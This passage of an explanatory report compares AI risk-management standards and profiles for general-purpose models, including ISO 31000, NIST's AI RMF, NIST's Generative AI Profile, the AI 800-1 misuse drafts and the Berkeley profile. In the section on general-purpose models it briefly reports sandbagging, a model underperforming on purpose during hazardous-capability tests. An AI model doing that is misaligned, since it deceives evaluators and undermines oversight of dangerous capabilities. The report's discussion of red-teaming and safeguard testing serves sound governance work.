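# AI risk-management standards profiles for general-purpose and foundation models

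## What standards, frameworks and profiles are, and why general-purpose models need their own

A general-purpose AI model, which some authors call a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Familiar examples are the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. A company that builds one has to work out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad that would be, what to do about it, and who should check the answers. These questions are much older than AI, and standards bodies wrote general procedures for them long ago. A profile adapts such a procedure to one technology, sector or use. Since 2023, several groups have written profiles for general-purpose models. Most are voluntary, though some laws now refer to them.

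### One demand in six forms

People in this field use "principle", "standard" and "framework" loosely, sometimes for the same document. The differences show up if we follow one demand, that developers test a model before release, from its vaguest form to its most concrete.

- A principle is an aim broad enough for many parties to sign, such as "AI should be safe". The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has a well-known set for AI. Testing follows from the aim, but how much testing, by whom and when all stay open.
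- A law makes the demand binding. A legislature names who must test, and an authority can penalise those who don't. Legislators often leave open what a good test consists of.
- A standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed through a set procedure. At ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, technical committees do the drafting, and every national member with an interest in the subject may sit on them. Some standards contain requirements ("the organisation shall test against written criteria and keep the results"), and an outsider can find that a company meets them or doesn't. Others contain only advice. A management-system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, concerns how an organisation runs its processes, as opposed to how its product performs.
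- A framework is looser, an organised set of outcomes from which users pick. The important one here is the AI Risk Management Framework, or AI RMF, from the US standards agency NIST. On testing, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) has this: "AI systems should be tested before their deployment and regularly while in operation."
- A profile narrows that sentence for one technology. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, ask developers to use red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model fail or do harm. The testers should interact with the model extensively and look for dangerous capabilities.
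- A control is the specific measure. For example, a team that did not train the model spends two weeks trying to get instructions for a nerve agent out of it, and a named executive signs the release only if the team fails.

The documents higher up the list do not specify the two weeks, the nerve agent or the executive, so somebody had to decide on them. Two companies can follow the same principle with controls of very different strength. A control can also be in place and have no effect. ISO's *Risk management* (2018) defines a control as a measure that "maintains and/or modifies risk", and adds in a note that controls may not always have the intended or assumed effect.

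### The risk process of ISO 31000

That 2018 document, ISO 31000, is sixteen pages of advice for any organisation and any kind of risk. Its process is a good starting point because the AI documents closely resemble it. The OECD compared AI risk frameworks in *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* and found that all of them follow a similar process.

Suppose a company sells software that examines chest X-rays and flags those that may show a tumour. Under ISO 31000 it would go through roughly these steps (the details are invented):

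1. Set the scope, context and criteria. The company writes down which hospitals will use the software, on which patients, with what supervision. It also decides how much risk it will accept, for instance no more missed tumours than a radiologist working alone.
2. Identify the risks. The training images may lack a common brand of scanner. Radiologists may look less carefully once they have the software.
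3. Analyse them. The company tests the software on images from the missing scanner and finds that it overlooks 6% of tumours instead of 2%.
4. Evaluate them. This is the step that people tend to run together with the previous one. It means holding the result against the criteria from step 1, which, in the textbook account of eCampusOntario's *ISO 31000:2018*, settles the scale, significance and priority of each risk.
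5. Treat them. The company could retrain the software, forbid its use with that scanner, or require a second human reader.
6. Monitor and review. Hospitals report misses, and the company goes back through the earlier steps when something changes.

Consultation with the people affected and record-keeping run alongside all six.

The result depends almost entirely on the risk criteria, but ISO doesn't set them. It leaves top management to establish "the amount and type of risk that may or may not be taken". A company with reckless criteria could follow every later step correctly and still release a dangerous product.

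Definitions of risk also differ. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the effect can be good or bad and the objectives are, in practice, the organisation's own. Harm to outsiders therefore counts to the extent that the organisation has made avoiding it an objective. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* treats risk as the likelihood of adverse impacts on people, the environment and society, including impacts through a company's business partners. Two correct risk assessments of the same model can disagree because they use different definitions.

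ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, published an AI version of ISO 31000 in February 2023. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), or ISO/IEC 23894, keeps that standard's clause structure and adds AI-specific advice in places. Europe's standards bodies adopted the text unchanged a year later, as CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024) records. The additions are uneven. The AI version gives no further guidance on three of ISO 31000's eight risk-management principles, and its clause on integrating risk management into an organisation is one sentence referring the reader back to ISO 31000.

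ISO/IEC's additions to the ordinary risk-management process are often reasons why it will be harder to carry out. Some AI systems keep learning after release, so an assessment can go out of date even if no one changes the product. The technology is young, so there may be little historical information for estimating likelihoods. Developers should keep track of how customers use their systems, but contracts and intellectual property can prevent this. In that case, ISO/IEC advises developers to record the restriction in the risk process and revisit it when business conditions change. This is sensible, but developers still won't know how customers use the system. Three annexes give common objectives, sources of risk, and an example of how the process fits the life cycle of an AI system.

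### How the AI RMF works

NIST divides the AI RMF, which it is now revising, into four functions. Govern covers policies, responsibilities and culture, and applies to the other three. Map means establishing what a system is for, where people will use it and whom it could affect. Measure covers testing and tracking. Manage covers the decisions that follow, including whether to release the system.

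Each function is divided into categories, nineteen in all, and the categories are divided into 72 subcategories. The codes used throughout the later literature come from this structure. "Map 1.5" is the fifth subcategory of Map's first category, which concerns context. The subcategory reads, in full, "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented." Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation has decided to accept.

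The subcategories build on one another. The X-ray company would document its software's intended purpose and setting (Map 1.1) and its own risk tolerance (Map 1.5). It would test the software in conditions like those in a hospital (Measure 2.3), show that the remaining risk does not exceed that tolerance (Measure 2.6), and then decide whether to proceed (Manage 1.1). After release, it would monitor the software in use (Measure 2.4) and keep a way to shut it off (Manage 2.4).

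The OECD matches NIST's Map function to the scoping step in ISO 31000, Measure to assessment, and Manage to treatment. A table that matches the items of one standard or law to those of another is called a crosswalk, and companies use crosswalks to avoid doing the same work twice. The match between NIST and ISO 31000 is only approximate. For example, NIST already asks for an estimate of each impact's likelihood and magnitude in Map 5.1, which ISO 31000 treats as part of analysis. NIST also spreads monitoring, a single step in ISO 31000, over Govern, Measure and Manage.

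The second part of the vocabulary is a list of what makes an AI system trustworthy. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) has seven entries:

- validity and reliability (the system does the job it is for, and keeps doing it)
- safety
- security, along with resilience when something goes wrong
- accountability and transparency
- outputs that people can explain and interpret
- protection of privacy
- fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias in check

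Subcategories 2.5 to 2.11 of Measure each cover one of these characteristics, in order. The characteristics can conflict. A developer that stores every conversation will catch more attackers but give its users less privacy. NIST leaves such trade-offs to the organisation and wants it to record measurements so that others can trace how it decided.

NIST leaves many other decisions to the organisation. The actions in the framework "do not constitute a checklist", and a user may apply all the subcategories or a selection. An organisation can satisfy Map 1.5 with any risk tolerance, high or low, as long as the tolerance is documented. In one firmer passage, which Barrett and colleagues quote, NIST says that if a system presents unacceptable risks, such as catastrophic ones, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them. However, NIST sets no numerical threshold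 for "unacceptable". A claim to "follow the AI RMF" is therefore hard to assess unless the claimant says which subcategories it applied and what tolerance it chose.

### Who checks

An outsider who reads such a claim wants assurance, meaning justified confidence that it is true. How much confidence is justified depends on who checked the claim, what they checked it against, and how much they could see.

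| Kind of check | Who checks | Against what | With what access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The developer's own staff | Any document the developer chooses | Potentially everything, including unreleased models |
| Audit | Someone who did not do the work, inside the company or outside it | Criteria stated in advance | Whatever the developer grants, often by contract |
| Certification | An independent body, which issues a written statement | The requirements of a published standard | Records, interviews and samples within an agreed scope |
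| Regulatory inspection | A public authority | The law and the authority's own guidance | Whatever the law entitles it to demand |

The boundaries are less clear than the table suggests. Under Measure 1.3, NIST asks that regular assessments involve internal experts who were not front-line developers "and/or" independent assessors, so colleagues from another team are enough. NIST notes that independent review can reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest, which is the usual argument for going beyond internal review.

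Certification needs a standard that contains requirements. ISO states that nobody can be certified against ISO 31000, though auditors may use it as a benchmark. OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the AI RMF as non-binding, and users choose which parts of it to apply, so it is also poorly suited to certification. ISO/IEC 42001 contains requirements, and companies can be certified against it.

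Banking offers an example of inspection. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, published a framework that its examiners follow to judge how banks use AI. The document uses the term "super intelligence", and NIST now also files its own AI work under that heading on its *Super intelligence* (2017) page. The OCC's framework includes testing, documentation, vendor risk and the bank's own internal audit.

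Access probably matters more than the other columns. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that a red team met and wrote a report. To judge how good the red team was, the auditor would need to test the model, preferably including a version without its safeguards, and see the attempts the report left out.

### Where general-purpose models strain the process

The process suits the X-ray software well because the software has one use and a known kind of user, and counting the tumours it misses largely shows whether it works. A general-purpose model differs in four ways, each of which causes problems at a different point in the process.

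A general-purpose model has no single intended use. NIST's first characteristic is validity, and Wiley Connect's *NIST Releases AI Risk Management Framework, Expected to Be a Critical Tool* quotes the framework's definition of validation, which refers to the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". The X-ray company can meet that definition. The developer of a language model that writes contracts, tutors children and debugs software cannot, unless it validates the model separately for every use it thinks of. Map 1.1 (intended purposes and settings) and Measure 2.3 (conditions similar to deployment) raise the same difficulty. Barrett and colleagues instead ask which uses, misuses and abuses the developer could reasonably foresee. A developer can answer that question, but the answer is much longer and must account for people who want to do harm, which is rarely a concern with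 a tumour detector.

The model's abilities are also partly unknown until it exists. Engineers train the X-ray software to find tumours and can test whether it does, but the developer of a general-purpose model trains it on a broad mass of data and then investigates what it can do. Barrett and colleagues recommend red-teaming partly to discover dangerous capabilities and other emergent properties, meaning ones that nobody designed in. In ISO 31000 an organisation identifies a risk and then analyses it, and NIST expects the Map function to yield enough knowledge for a first decision on whether to develop the system. With a general-purpose model, much of the identifying has to wait for tests on a finished or half-finished model, after the developer has spent most of the money. It helps that NIST says the process should be iterative, and Barrett and colleagues go further and want the go/no-go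 decision repeated at each major stage or investment. They also warn of sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability during a test for hazardous capabilities, which is not a worry with an X-ray classifier.

Downstream developers build products on general-purpose models made by upstream developers, so a flaw in one model can also turn up in all the products built on it. In an invented example, each of 100 hospitals has a 1% chance in a given year that its diagnostic software has a serious hidden fault. If 100 unrelated suppliers wrote the software, about one hospital has a fault in an average year, and the chance that all of them do is 0.01 to the power of 100, which is effectively zero. If all 100 products rest on one model and inherit its faults, the average is still one hospital a year, but it comes from a 1% chance that every hospital fails at once, with no unaffected hospital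 to take the patients. Product makers who estimate likelihood and magnitude for their own products, as Map 5.1 suggests, will get the same figures in both cases. Only someone looking across the products can see the difference, and Barrett and colleagues accordingly list correlated failures across high-stakes fields among the possible causes of catastrophic impact.

The upstream developer is the obvious party to look, but it often can't see the products. NIST acknowledges that those in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often lack full visibility into the other stages or control over them. The downstream developer knows its users, but it did not choose the training data and may never see the test results. Manage 3.2 calls for it to monitor the pre-trained models it builds on, but it can do so only from the outside. Nobody has settled how to divide the work. After a workshop in May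 2026 with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users among the matters still to clarify.

This contrast is partly a matter of degree. Hospitals will use the X-ray software on kinds of patients it was never tested on, and its maker won't see every use. The AI RMF also covers general-purpose models, since NIST wrote it to be "use-case agnostic" and none of the 72 subcategories excludes them. But a developer could answer Map 1.1 with "any lawful task involving text" and learn nothing from doing so. The general documents don't specify which misuses to look for, which tests to run, when to stop, or what to tell the companies downstream. A separate profile is worth having only if it supplies these specifics rather than merely restating the subcategories.

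### The first profiles

NIST's framework provided for profiles from the start. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023 after three workshops and two public drafts. *AI RMF Profiles* (2023), its closing chapter, describes several types. A use-case profile applies the framework to one setting, such as hiring. A pair of temporal profiles describes how an organisation manages its AI risks now and how it wants to manage them, so that it can plan the work needed to close the gap. A cross-sectoral profile covers models or activities common to many sectors, and NIST's examples include the use of large language models. NIST prescribed no template, which is one reason the profiles that followed look so different.

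The Berkeley group published the first version of its profile later in 2023, before NIST had one for this technology. NIST released its Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. When Barrett and colleagues revised the Berkeley profile in January 2025, they added actions from NIST's.

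## NIST's Generative AI Profile and its draft guidelines on misuse

President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 told NIST, among other things, to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio or video, and to write guidelines for assessing and managing the safety of the most capable models. NIST completed the first task with the Generative AI Profile. The second led to guidelines on deliberate misuse, which appear never to have got beyond a second draft. The law firm Akin Gump, in *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), reported that NIST released the final profile and the first misuse draft on the same day, 26 July 2024. The profile covers twelve risks, most of them briefly, while the misuse guidelines cover one kind of risk in much more detail.

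### How the profile is built

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) draws on the work of a public working group that limited itself to four subjects: governance, testing before release, incident disclosure, and content provenance. Provenance means tracing, for example with watermarks, where a text or image came from and who has altered it. NIST released a draft on 29 April 2024 and the final version three months later. Newman, a co-author of the Berkeley profile, told Tech Policy Press in *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* that the final version was "more clear and comprehensive in many instances".

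The first part of the profile describes twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to know-how for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence, often called hallucination.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement to self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks of personal data, and inferences about people from scattered information.
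5. Environmental impacts, mainly from the energy that training and use consume.
6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too much alike.
7. Human-AI configuration: people trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it.
8. Information integrity: cheap misinformation and disinformation.
9. Information security: help for hackers, and attacks on the model itself.
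10. Intellectual property, such as copied text or exposed trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including synthetic sexual images of children and of adults who never consented.
12. Value chain and component integration: flawed or untraceable datasets and models from third parties.

NIST limited the list to risks that had an evidence base in mid-2024 and left out any it considered speculative, so there is no entry for a model that deceives its developers or evades their control. NIST said that later versions might add risks. The next revision could also remove some, because at least three entries (5, 6 and 8) touch on subjects that the White House told NIST in 2025 to take out of the AI RMF.

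The second, much longer part consists of tables of 212 suggested actions. Each action has a code that ties it to a subcategory of the AI RMF. For instance, GV-1.3-007 is the seventh action under Govern 1.3. The prefixes MP, MS and MG stand for Map, Measure and Manage. NIST also tags each action with the risks it addresses, so a reader interested only in privacy can find the relevant rows.

The tables cover 49 of the 72 subcategories. The 23 they omit include two important ones: Map 1.5, where an organisation determines its risk tolerance, and Manage 1.1, where it decides whether to go ahead with a system. NIST does include some actions on tolerances and approval under Govern 1.3. NIST says it concentrated on the working group's four subjects and may add the missing subcategories later.

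The same choice of subjects also affects how many actions each risk gets, so the counts don't show which risks NIST considers worst. More than 70 actions are tagged for information integrity, largely because so many of them concern provenance. About 30 are tagged for CBRN weapons, 18 for confabulation and four for environmental impacts.

### Confabulation: from description to action

NIST attributes confabulation to the way language models predict the next word from statistical patterns in their training data, since a likely continuation may be false. The problem is worse with open-ended requests for long answers and in fields that need expert knowledge. NIST's example is a false summary of a patient's records that leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Models may also invent citations or reasoning to support a wrong answer, which makes people trust it more.

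Action MS-2.5-003 deals with the invented citations. It begins "Review and verify sources and citations in GAI system outputs", and NIST wants this done both before and after release. An auditor could confirm from the records that a developer did the work at both stages, but would find it much harder to show that the developer had failed, because NIST gives no sample size, acceptable error rate or consequence. Suppose one developer checks 20 citations and finds 5 false ones, while another checks 20,000 against a library database and finds 200. Both have carried out the action, although their error rates are 25% and 1%.

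The auditor needs two other actions to reach a pass or a fail. In GV-1.3-002, NIST suggests that organisations set minimum performance thresholds and use them when approving a release. In MG-3.2-009, it suggests retraining or retiring pre-trained models that perform outside defined limits. If the second developer had written down a limit of 2% in advance, an auditor could check the 1% against it, and could later check what happened if the rate rose to 3%. The three actions are far more useful together, but they sit in three different tables, and nothing in the profile requires a developer that adopts one to adopt the others.

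MS-2.13-001 is more demanding than most of the profile's actions. NIST asks developers to show that each metric measures what they intend it to measure, and to estimate its error. For example, a check that cited papers exist won't catch a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. Few of the other actions would expose that kind of flaw in a metric.

### Weapons information: from description to action

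NIST makes cautious claims about CBRN weapons. It accepts that language models could help people without scientific training analyse or combine public information. It also cites studies which found that models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers, and notes that making a weapon still takes expertise, materials and equipment. NIST expected specialised biological design tools to add capabilities that text-based models lacked. This assessment covers models from 2024 and earlier, so it is not a sound basis for estimating what current models can do.

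The actions are easier to follow in the order in which a developer would use them:

- Before development, write a test plan and a response policy for highly capable models (GV-1.3-003), and bring in national security professionals where a system may raise such risks (GV-2.1-004).
- Take reasonable measures to review the training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate (MG-3.1-004).
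- Verify that the system properly handles requests for help with weapons (MS-2.6-006), and regularly test whether users can get round its safeguards (MS-2.6-007).
- Have a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk is unacceptable (GV-1.3-007).
- After release, keep monitoring, and evaluate whether the monitoring works (MG-4.1-002).

An auditor could use dated files to check part of this, because GV-1.3-003 calls for the developer to make the plan before the model. But "highly capable" is not defined, so a developer could decide that its model doesn't qualify. The action also oddly describes the evaluation as testing "whether the model may misuse CBRN information or capabilities", while the section describing the risk is about people who misuse the model. A red team would test these two possibilities differently.

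The halting plan in GV-1.3-007 has a bigger gap. An auditor can check that the plan exists, names someone with the authority to stop, and has been rehearsed. Whether the developer should have used it in a particular case depends on what counts as unacceptable risk. NIST gives examples under GV-1.3-006, such as imminent significant harm and the possibility of large-scale risks, but sets no threshold. Most of the other actions on the list have the same weakness, because terms such as "properly", "reasonable" and "where appropriate" leave the hard decision to the company being audited.

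### The misuse guidelines, objective by objective

The executive order's other task went to the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up internally to develop the science of AI safety. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), numbered NIST AI 800-1, is the second and fuller draft of the institute's guidelines. The executive order defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The guidelines cover only deliberate misuse, such as weapons development, cyberattacks and sexual images of children, and apply mainly to the company that first builds the model.

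The institute set seven objectives and divided them into twenty practices. For each practice, it gives recommendations and lists documents that would show whether the developer carried it out.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer looks at comparable models already in use ("proxy models") and forecasts what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles. Each names an attacker, the chain of tasks the attacker must complete, the tasks where the model would help, and the resulting harm. For each profile the developer estimates likelihood and impact.
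2. Plan to manage it. The developer matches each worrying capability to safeguards, explains why they should be adequate, and writes down what it will do if tests show that they aren't.
3. Protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run it without any of the developer's monitoring. The recommendations include limits on staff access and rules that require two people to act together. A developer whose safety case depends on secrecy should build the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.
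4. Measure the risk. Cheap automated tests come first, and expensive ones follow if the results are worrying or unclear. Testers should try to get the best performance they can out of the model, as an attacker would. Red teams then attack the safeguards with at least as much information as a real attacker would have.
5. Mitigate the risk before deployment. The developer needs evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it. It then estimates the remaining risk, considers leaving a margin of safety, and modifies or delays the release if the risk is too high.
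6. Monitor and respond to misuse. This covers automated detection, incident drills, channels for reporting problems, and payments to people who find flaws. It also includes a "safe harbour", a published promise not to sue or ban outside researchers who test the model in good faith.
7. Disclose the practices. The developer publishes regular transparency reports, shares details with other companies in the supply chain, and reports misuse incidents.

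The misuse draft differs most clearly from the profile on red-teaming. The profile's MS-2.6-007 is a single sentence on regularly evaluating whether people can circumvent the safety measures. Practice 4.2 of the misuse draft would have the developer record each red team's goal, expertise, resources, time and level of access, along with the team's own view of what the result means. An auditor could then see, for example, that three generalists had two days with the public version of a model, and conclude that their failure to extract anything dangerous is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

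One appendix sorts tests by how closely they resemble real misuse. Multiple-choice quizzes are among the least realistic. A more realistic test is an "uplift study", in which novices attempt a task with the model's help, sometimes in a laboratory, and may work with a harmless agent that resembles a dangerous one. Another appendix, on chemical and biological risks, distinguishes several kinds of actor, including an organised violent group, a lone expert with a doctorate, and a lone actor with little expertise. These distinctions affect test design because a model may save the expert a week without helping the novice, and a study that recruits only novices would miss that gain.

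NIST acknowledged that safeguards are often brittle, that test results may not carry over to real situations, and that imitating an attacker realistically can be too dangerous or unethical to attempt. It added that following every practice cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse the model.

### Marginal risk

The January 2025 draft applies to marginal risk, the institute's term for the additional or novel risk that a model introduces. The baseline is what attackers could do without the new model, using search engines, textbooks and existing models. Without this baseline, a developer would have to treat a model as dangerous for reciting a chemistry textbook that anyone can borrow.

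The idea can be written as a subtraction. Let *n* be the number of attempts at some attack per year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *D* the damage from a success. With the subscript 0 for the world without the model and 1 for the world with it:

marginal risk = (*n*₁ × *p*₁ × *D*) − (*n*₀ × *p*₀ × *D*)

In a hypothetical case, 100 people a year attempt an attack without the model and 1% succeed, so there is one success a year. With the model, the success rate rises to 2%, and 150 people try because the attack looks easier. That gives three successes, two more than before. An uplift study would measure the rise from 1% to 2% but not the extra 50 attempts, so a developer relying on the study alone would estimate that the model adds one success instead of two. The institute's recommendations therefore cover the number of attackers, their motivation, and existing barriers such as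 controls on materials, as well as what the model can do.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the estimate of marginal risk. The institute tells developers to count existing models among the tools that attackers already have. If five companies release models in turn, and each raises the success rate by one percentage point over the last, each can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point even though the rate has gone from 1% to 6%. The institute's advice to update estimates when the wider ecosystem changes helps a little, since the later companies would notice the higher starting point, but it doesn't make any of them responsible for the total.

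Marginal risk also affects the burden of proof. In Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's Draft Document* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues asked the institute to affirm that its guidelines should not discourage developers from releasing model weights for anyone to download unless there is evidence of marginal risk. This protects a valuable practice from vague fears. But evidence is sometimes missing only because the tests are weak, and the institute notes that developers have very limited options for undoing a release once the weights are widely available. The argument is probably stronger for threats that have good tests.

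### What changed between the drafts

The institute received comments from more than 70 experts on its July 2024 draft. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* lists the main changes made in January 2025. NIST added appendices on evaluation, chemical and biological risk, and cyber risk. It also gave marginal risk more prominence, adapted the guidelines to open models, and wrote advice for others in the supply chain, such as cloud providers and app stores.

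That list leaves out several places where the text became weaker. They show up when one sets the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the July draft, beside its successor:

| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Define a threshold for each threat profile and document it | Match capabilities to safeguards, and consider the organisation's risk tolerance |
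| Red teams | Rely on outside experts who are meaningfully independent | Treat independence as one factor among several |
| Release that is too risky | Consider modifying, delaying or cancelling it | Consider modifying or delaying it |
| Who learns about risk practices | People independent of development who can make deficiencies public | Other companies in the supply chain, as appropriate |
| Last resort | Possibly don't develop the model | Possibly delay its development |

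The first row matters most. An unacceptable-risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, at which development or deployment must stop until the risk is reduced. Under the July draft, an auditor could have compared the test results for a novice with a pathogen against a limit the developer had set specifically for that case. The January draft still calls for a record showing that each deployment was within the organisation's tolerances, but a company could express those in very general terms. One plausible reason for the change is that nobody knew how to measure such risks well enough to set a threshold. SIIA, a trade association for the software and information industry, had asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" wherever it had no technical guidance.

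Stanford's comments pulled mostly the other way, and some of them evidently had an effect. Bommasani and colleagues made three requests.

The first concerned tests that outsiders can reproduce. The July draft called for a description of each evaluation "in enough detail to reproduce it". Stanford HAI objected that this was too vague, noting that only three of fourteen major developers ran externally reproducible evaluations for intentional harm. It proposed naming the necessary elements: data collection, preprocessing, prompts, inference parameters (the settings used when running the model) and evaluator models. The January draft lists the same five items in the same order. Stanford also wanted developers to release evaluation code and report publicly on any overlap between training and test data. The institute didn't go that far. It kept its advice to avoid and measure overlap but didn't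 add a duty to publish the measurement.

Second, Stanford asked for stronger support for outside evaluators. The July draft already included a safe harbour, and the January draft has slightly more on documenting it. The revised practice omits one of the specifics Stanford wanted, a way for researchers to appeal when a developer accuses them of breaking its terms of service.

Third, Stanford asked for repeated risk assessments after release and for an explicit endorsement of adverse-event reporting, the kind of system doctors use to report a drug's side effects. The January draft, much like the July draft, recommends reporting misuse incidents to databases and other developers, but it does not endorse a reporting system that would let regulators track emerging risks. Stanford also warned that laboratory results are a lower bound on what a model can do, citing a study in which changing a prompt's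 formatting shifted accuracy by up to 76 points. The January draft tells testers to maximise performance by adjusting prompts, software and training.

Similar wording doesn't prove that Stanford caused a change, since many groups commented and some asked for the same things. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) points to changes that match the center's earlier feedback. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) called for attention to networks of interacting AI systems, where misuse of one can spread to others. NIST seems not to have acted on this request, since the practices in the January draft still treat one model at a time.

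### Where the draft stands

President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on 20 January 2025, five days after the second draft came out. Comments on the draft closed on 15 March, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. No final version appears to have followed. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* describing the draft as an active initiative as of August 2025, but this evidence is weak and already old. It is safest to describe the draft as unfinished but not clearly abandoned.

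Developers can still use NIST AI 800-1 even though it isn't final, and its recommendations on red-teaming are no less useful in draft form. But a company that says it follows the document should specify which draft, since only the July one has thresholds for each threat. The Generative AI Profile is final and has had more influence on later documents, including the Berkeley profile.

### Choosing the easy actions

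One criticism of the profile is that a developer can choose only the easy actions. All 212 are voluntary, and NIST does not rank them by importance, cost or effect. Within a few weeks, a developer could establish terms of service (GV-4.2-001), document its instructions to data annotators (MS-2.8-002) and list its AI systems in an inventory (GV-1.6-001). It could skip the independent evaluations in GV-3.2-001 and the halting plan in GV-1.3-007 and still truthfully say that it had implemented actions from the NIST profile.

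NIST leaves the choice open because its readers differ. It says a profile depends on the user's requirements, risk tolerance and resources, and notes that actions relevant to developers may not be relevant to those who only deploy a system. Its website describes the profile as a way to find actions that fit an organisation's own "goals and priorities". This is reasonable up to a point, since a small shop with a chatbot on its website doesn't need a test plan on nerve agents. Any ranking would also be difficult because the profile contains no data on how much harm each action prevents. NIST describes the science of AI measurement and safety as generally immature, and an official top ten based on guesswork might have kept companies using poor tests for years.

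But these reasons don't really cover the case that worries critics, a wealthy, large developer with a very capable model. NIST could have written a short core list for such companies and left everyone else free to choose. It also didn't separate individual actions for developers from those for deployers. The tables list relevant roles for each subcategory as a whole, with a warning that not every role applies to every action.

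The misuse guidelines contain a better compromise. Developers may replace a practice with another, but NIST suggests that they provide similar documentation and explain why the substitute works at least as well. Under this arrangement, a company that dropped independent red-teaming would have to write down its reasons, which an auditor could challenge. The arrangement is still voluntary, and a developer may keep the documentation private. Applying it to the profile would at least make omissions visible, and an outsider could learn more from a list of the actions a developer had rejected, with reasons, than from a list of those it had adopted.

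NIST may have a chance to offer firmer guidance in an AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water services. In April 2026 it published a concept note for the profile, an early step before a draft. Operators of critical infrastructure have more in common than users of generative AI do, which should make it easier to identify actions they should all take.

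## The Berkeley profile: responsibility, foreseeable harm and limits on acceptable risk

Unlike NIST's profile, the one from UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity sets out a short list of minimum steps for every user. The list includes setting limits on risk (Map 1.5) and deciding whether to go ahead with a model (Manage 1.1), the two important subcategories that NIST left out.

### Origin and scope

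In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) drafted guidance on catastrophic risks, assuming that NIST might not have the resources to write it in detail for the first AI RMF. They also urged NIST to produce a separate profile for general-purpose AI, partly to limit costs. Most AI systems are small and do one thing, so a separate profile could place heavy demands on the few organisations that build large general-purpose models without burdening everyone else. NIST released the framework in January 2023 without such a profile, and the Berkeley group published its own Version 1.0 later that year.

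Version 1.1 of the profile, from January 2025, has eight authors from three Berkeley centres. An announcement from one of these centres, CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics*, describes it as the first annual update. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work. The authors gathered comments from companies that build large models, among others, through virtual workshops, interviews and public drafts. They concede that best practice in the field is still new and that the guidance ultimately rests on their own judgement.

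Barrett and colleagues write mainly for developers of the largest and most capable models, whatever the size or type of organisation. Their guidance covers open and closed models, research projects, and models used only inside the organisation that developed them. They expect companies that build products on these models to need only the parts of the guidance that take fewer resources.

Most of the document consists of tables covering the AI RMF subcategory by subcategory. Each row has the NIST wording, the Berkeley guidance and a list of further reading, though some rows add nothing to NIST's text. Excerpts from NIST's Generative AI Profile and from its Playbook, a companion to the AI RMF with suggested actions, are in italics to distinguish them from Berkeley's own guidance. The document uses "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities.

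The nine baseline steps are:

1. Go through the other eight steps again at each go/no-go decision on a major stage or investment (Manage 1.1).
2. Take responsibility for the risks that your organisation is in a position to assess or manage (Govern 2.1).
3. Set thresholds that prevent unacceptable risks (Map 1.5).
4. Identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and impacts (Map 1.1).
5. Identify whether the model could cause significant, severe or catastrophic harm (Map 5.1).
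6. Use red teams and adversarial testing (Measure 1.1).
7. Track important risks even if nobody can measure them yet (Measure 1.1 and 3.2).
8. Apply controls throughout the model's life (Manage 1.3, 2.3 and 2.4).
9. Report risk factors to people inside and outside the organisation (Govern 4.2).

The Berkeley profile also calls for developers to record which controls they considered and explain their choices. A developer meets the baseline by applying the guidance for each step "appropriately", so it can still do very little, but it can't skip a whole step, such as red-teaming. The steps on testing, tracking, controls, reporting and release all depend on the other four, in which developers decide who does the work, what could go wrong, how bad it could be and how much risk is too much.

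### Who takes responsibility

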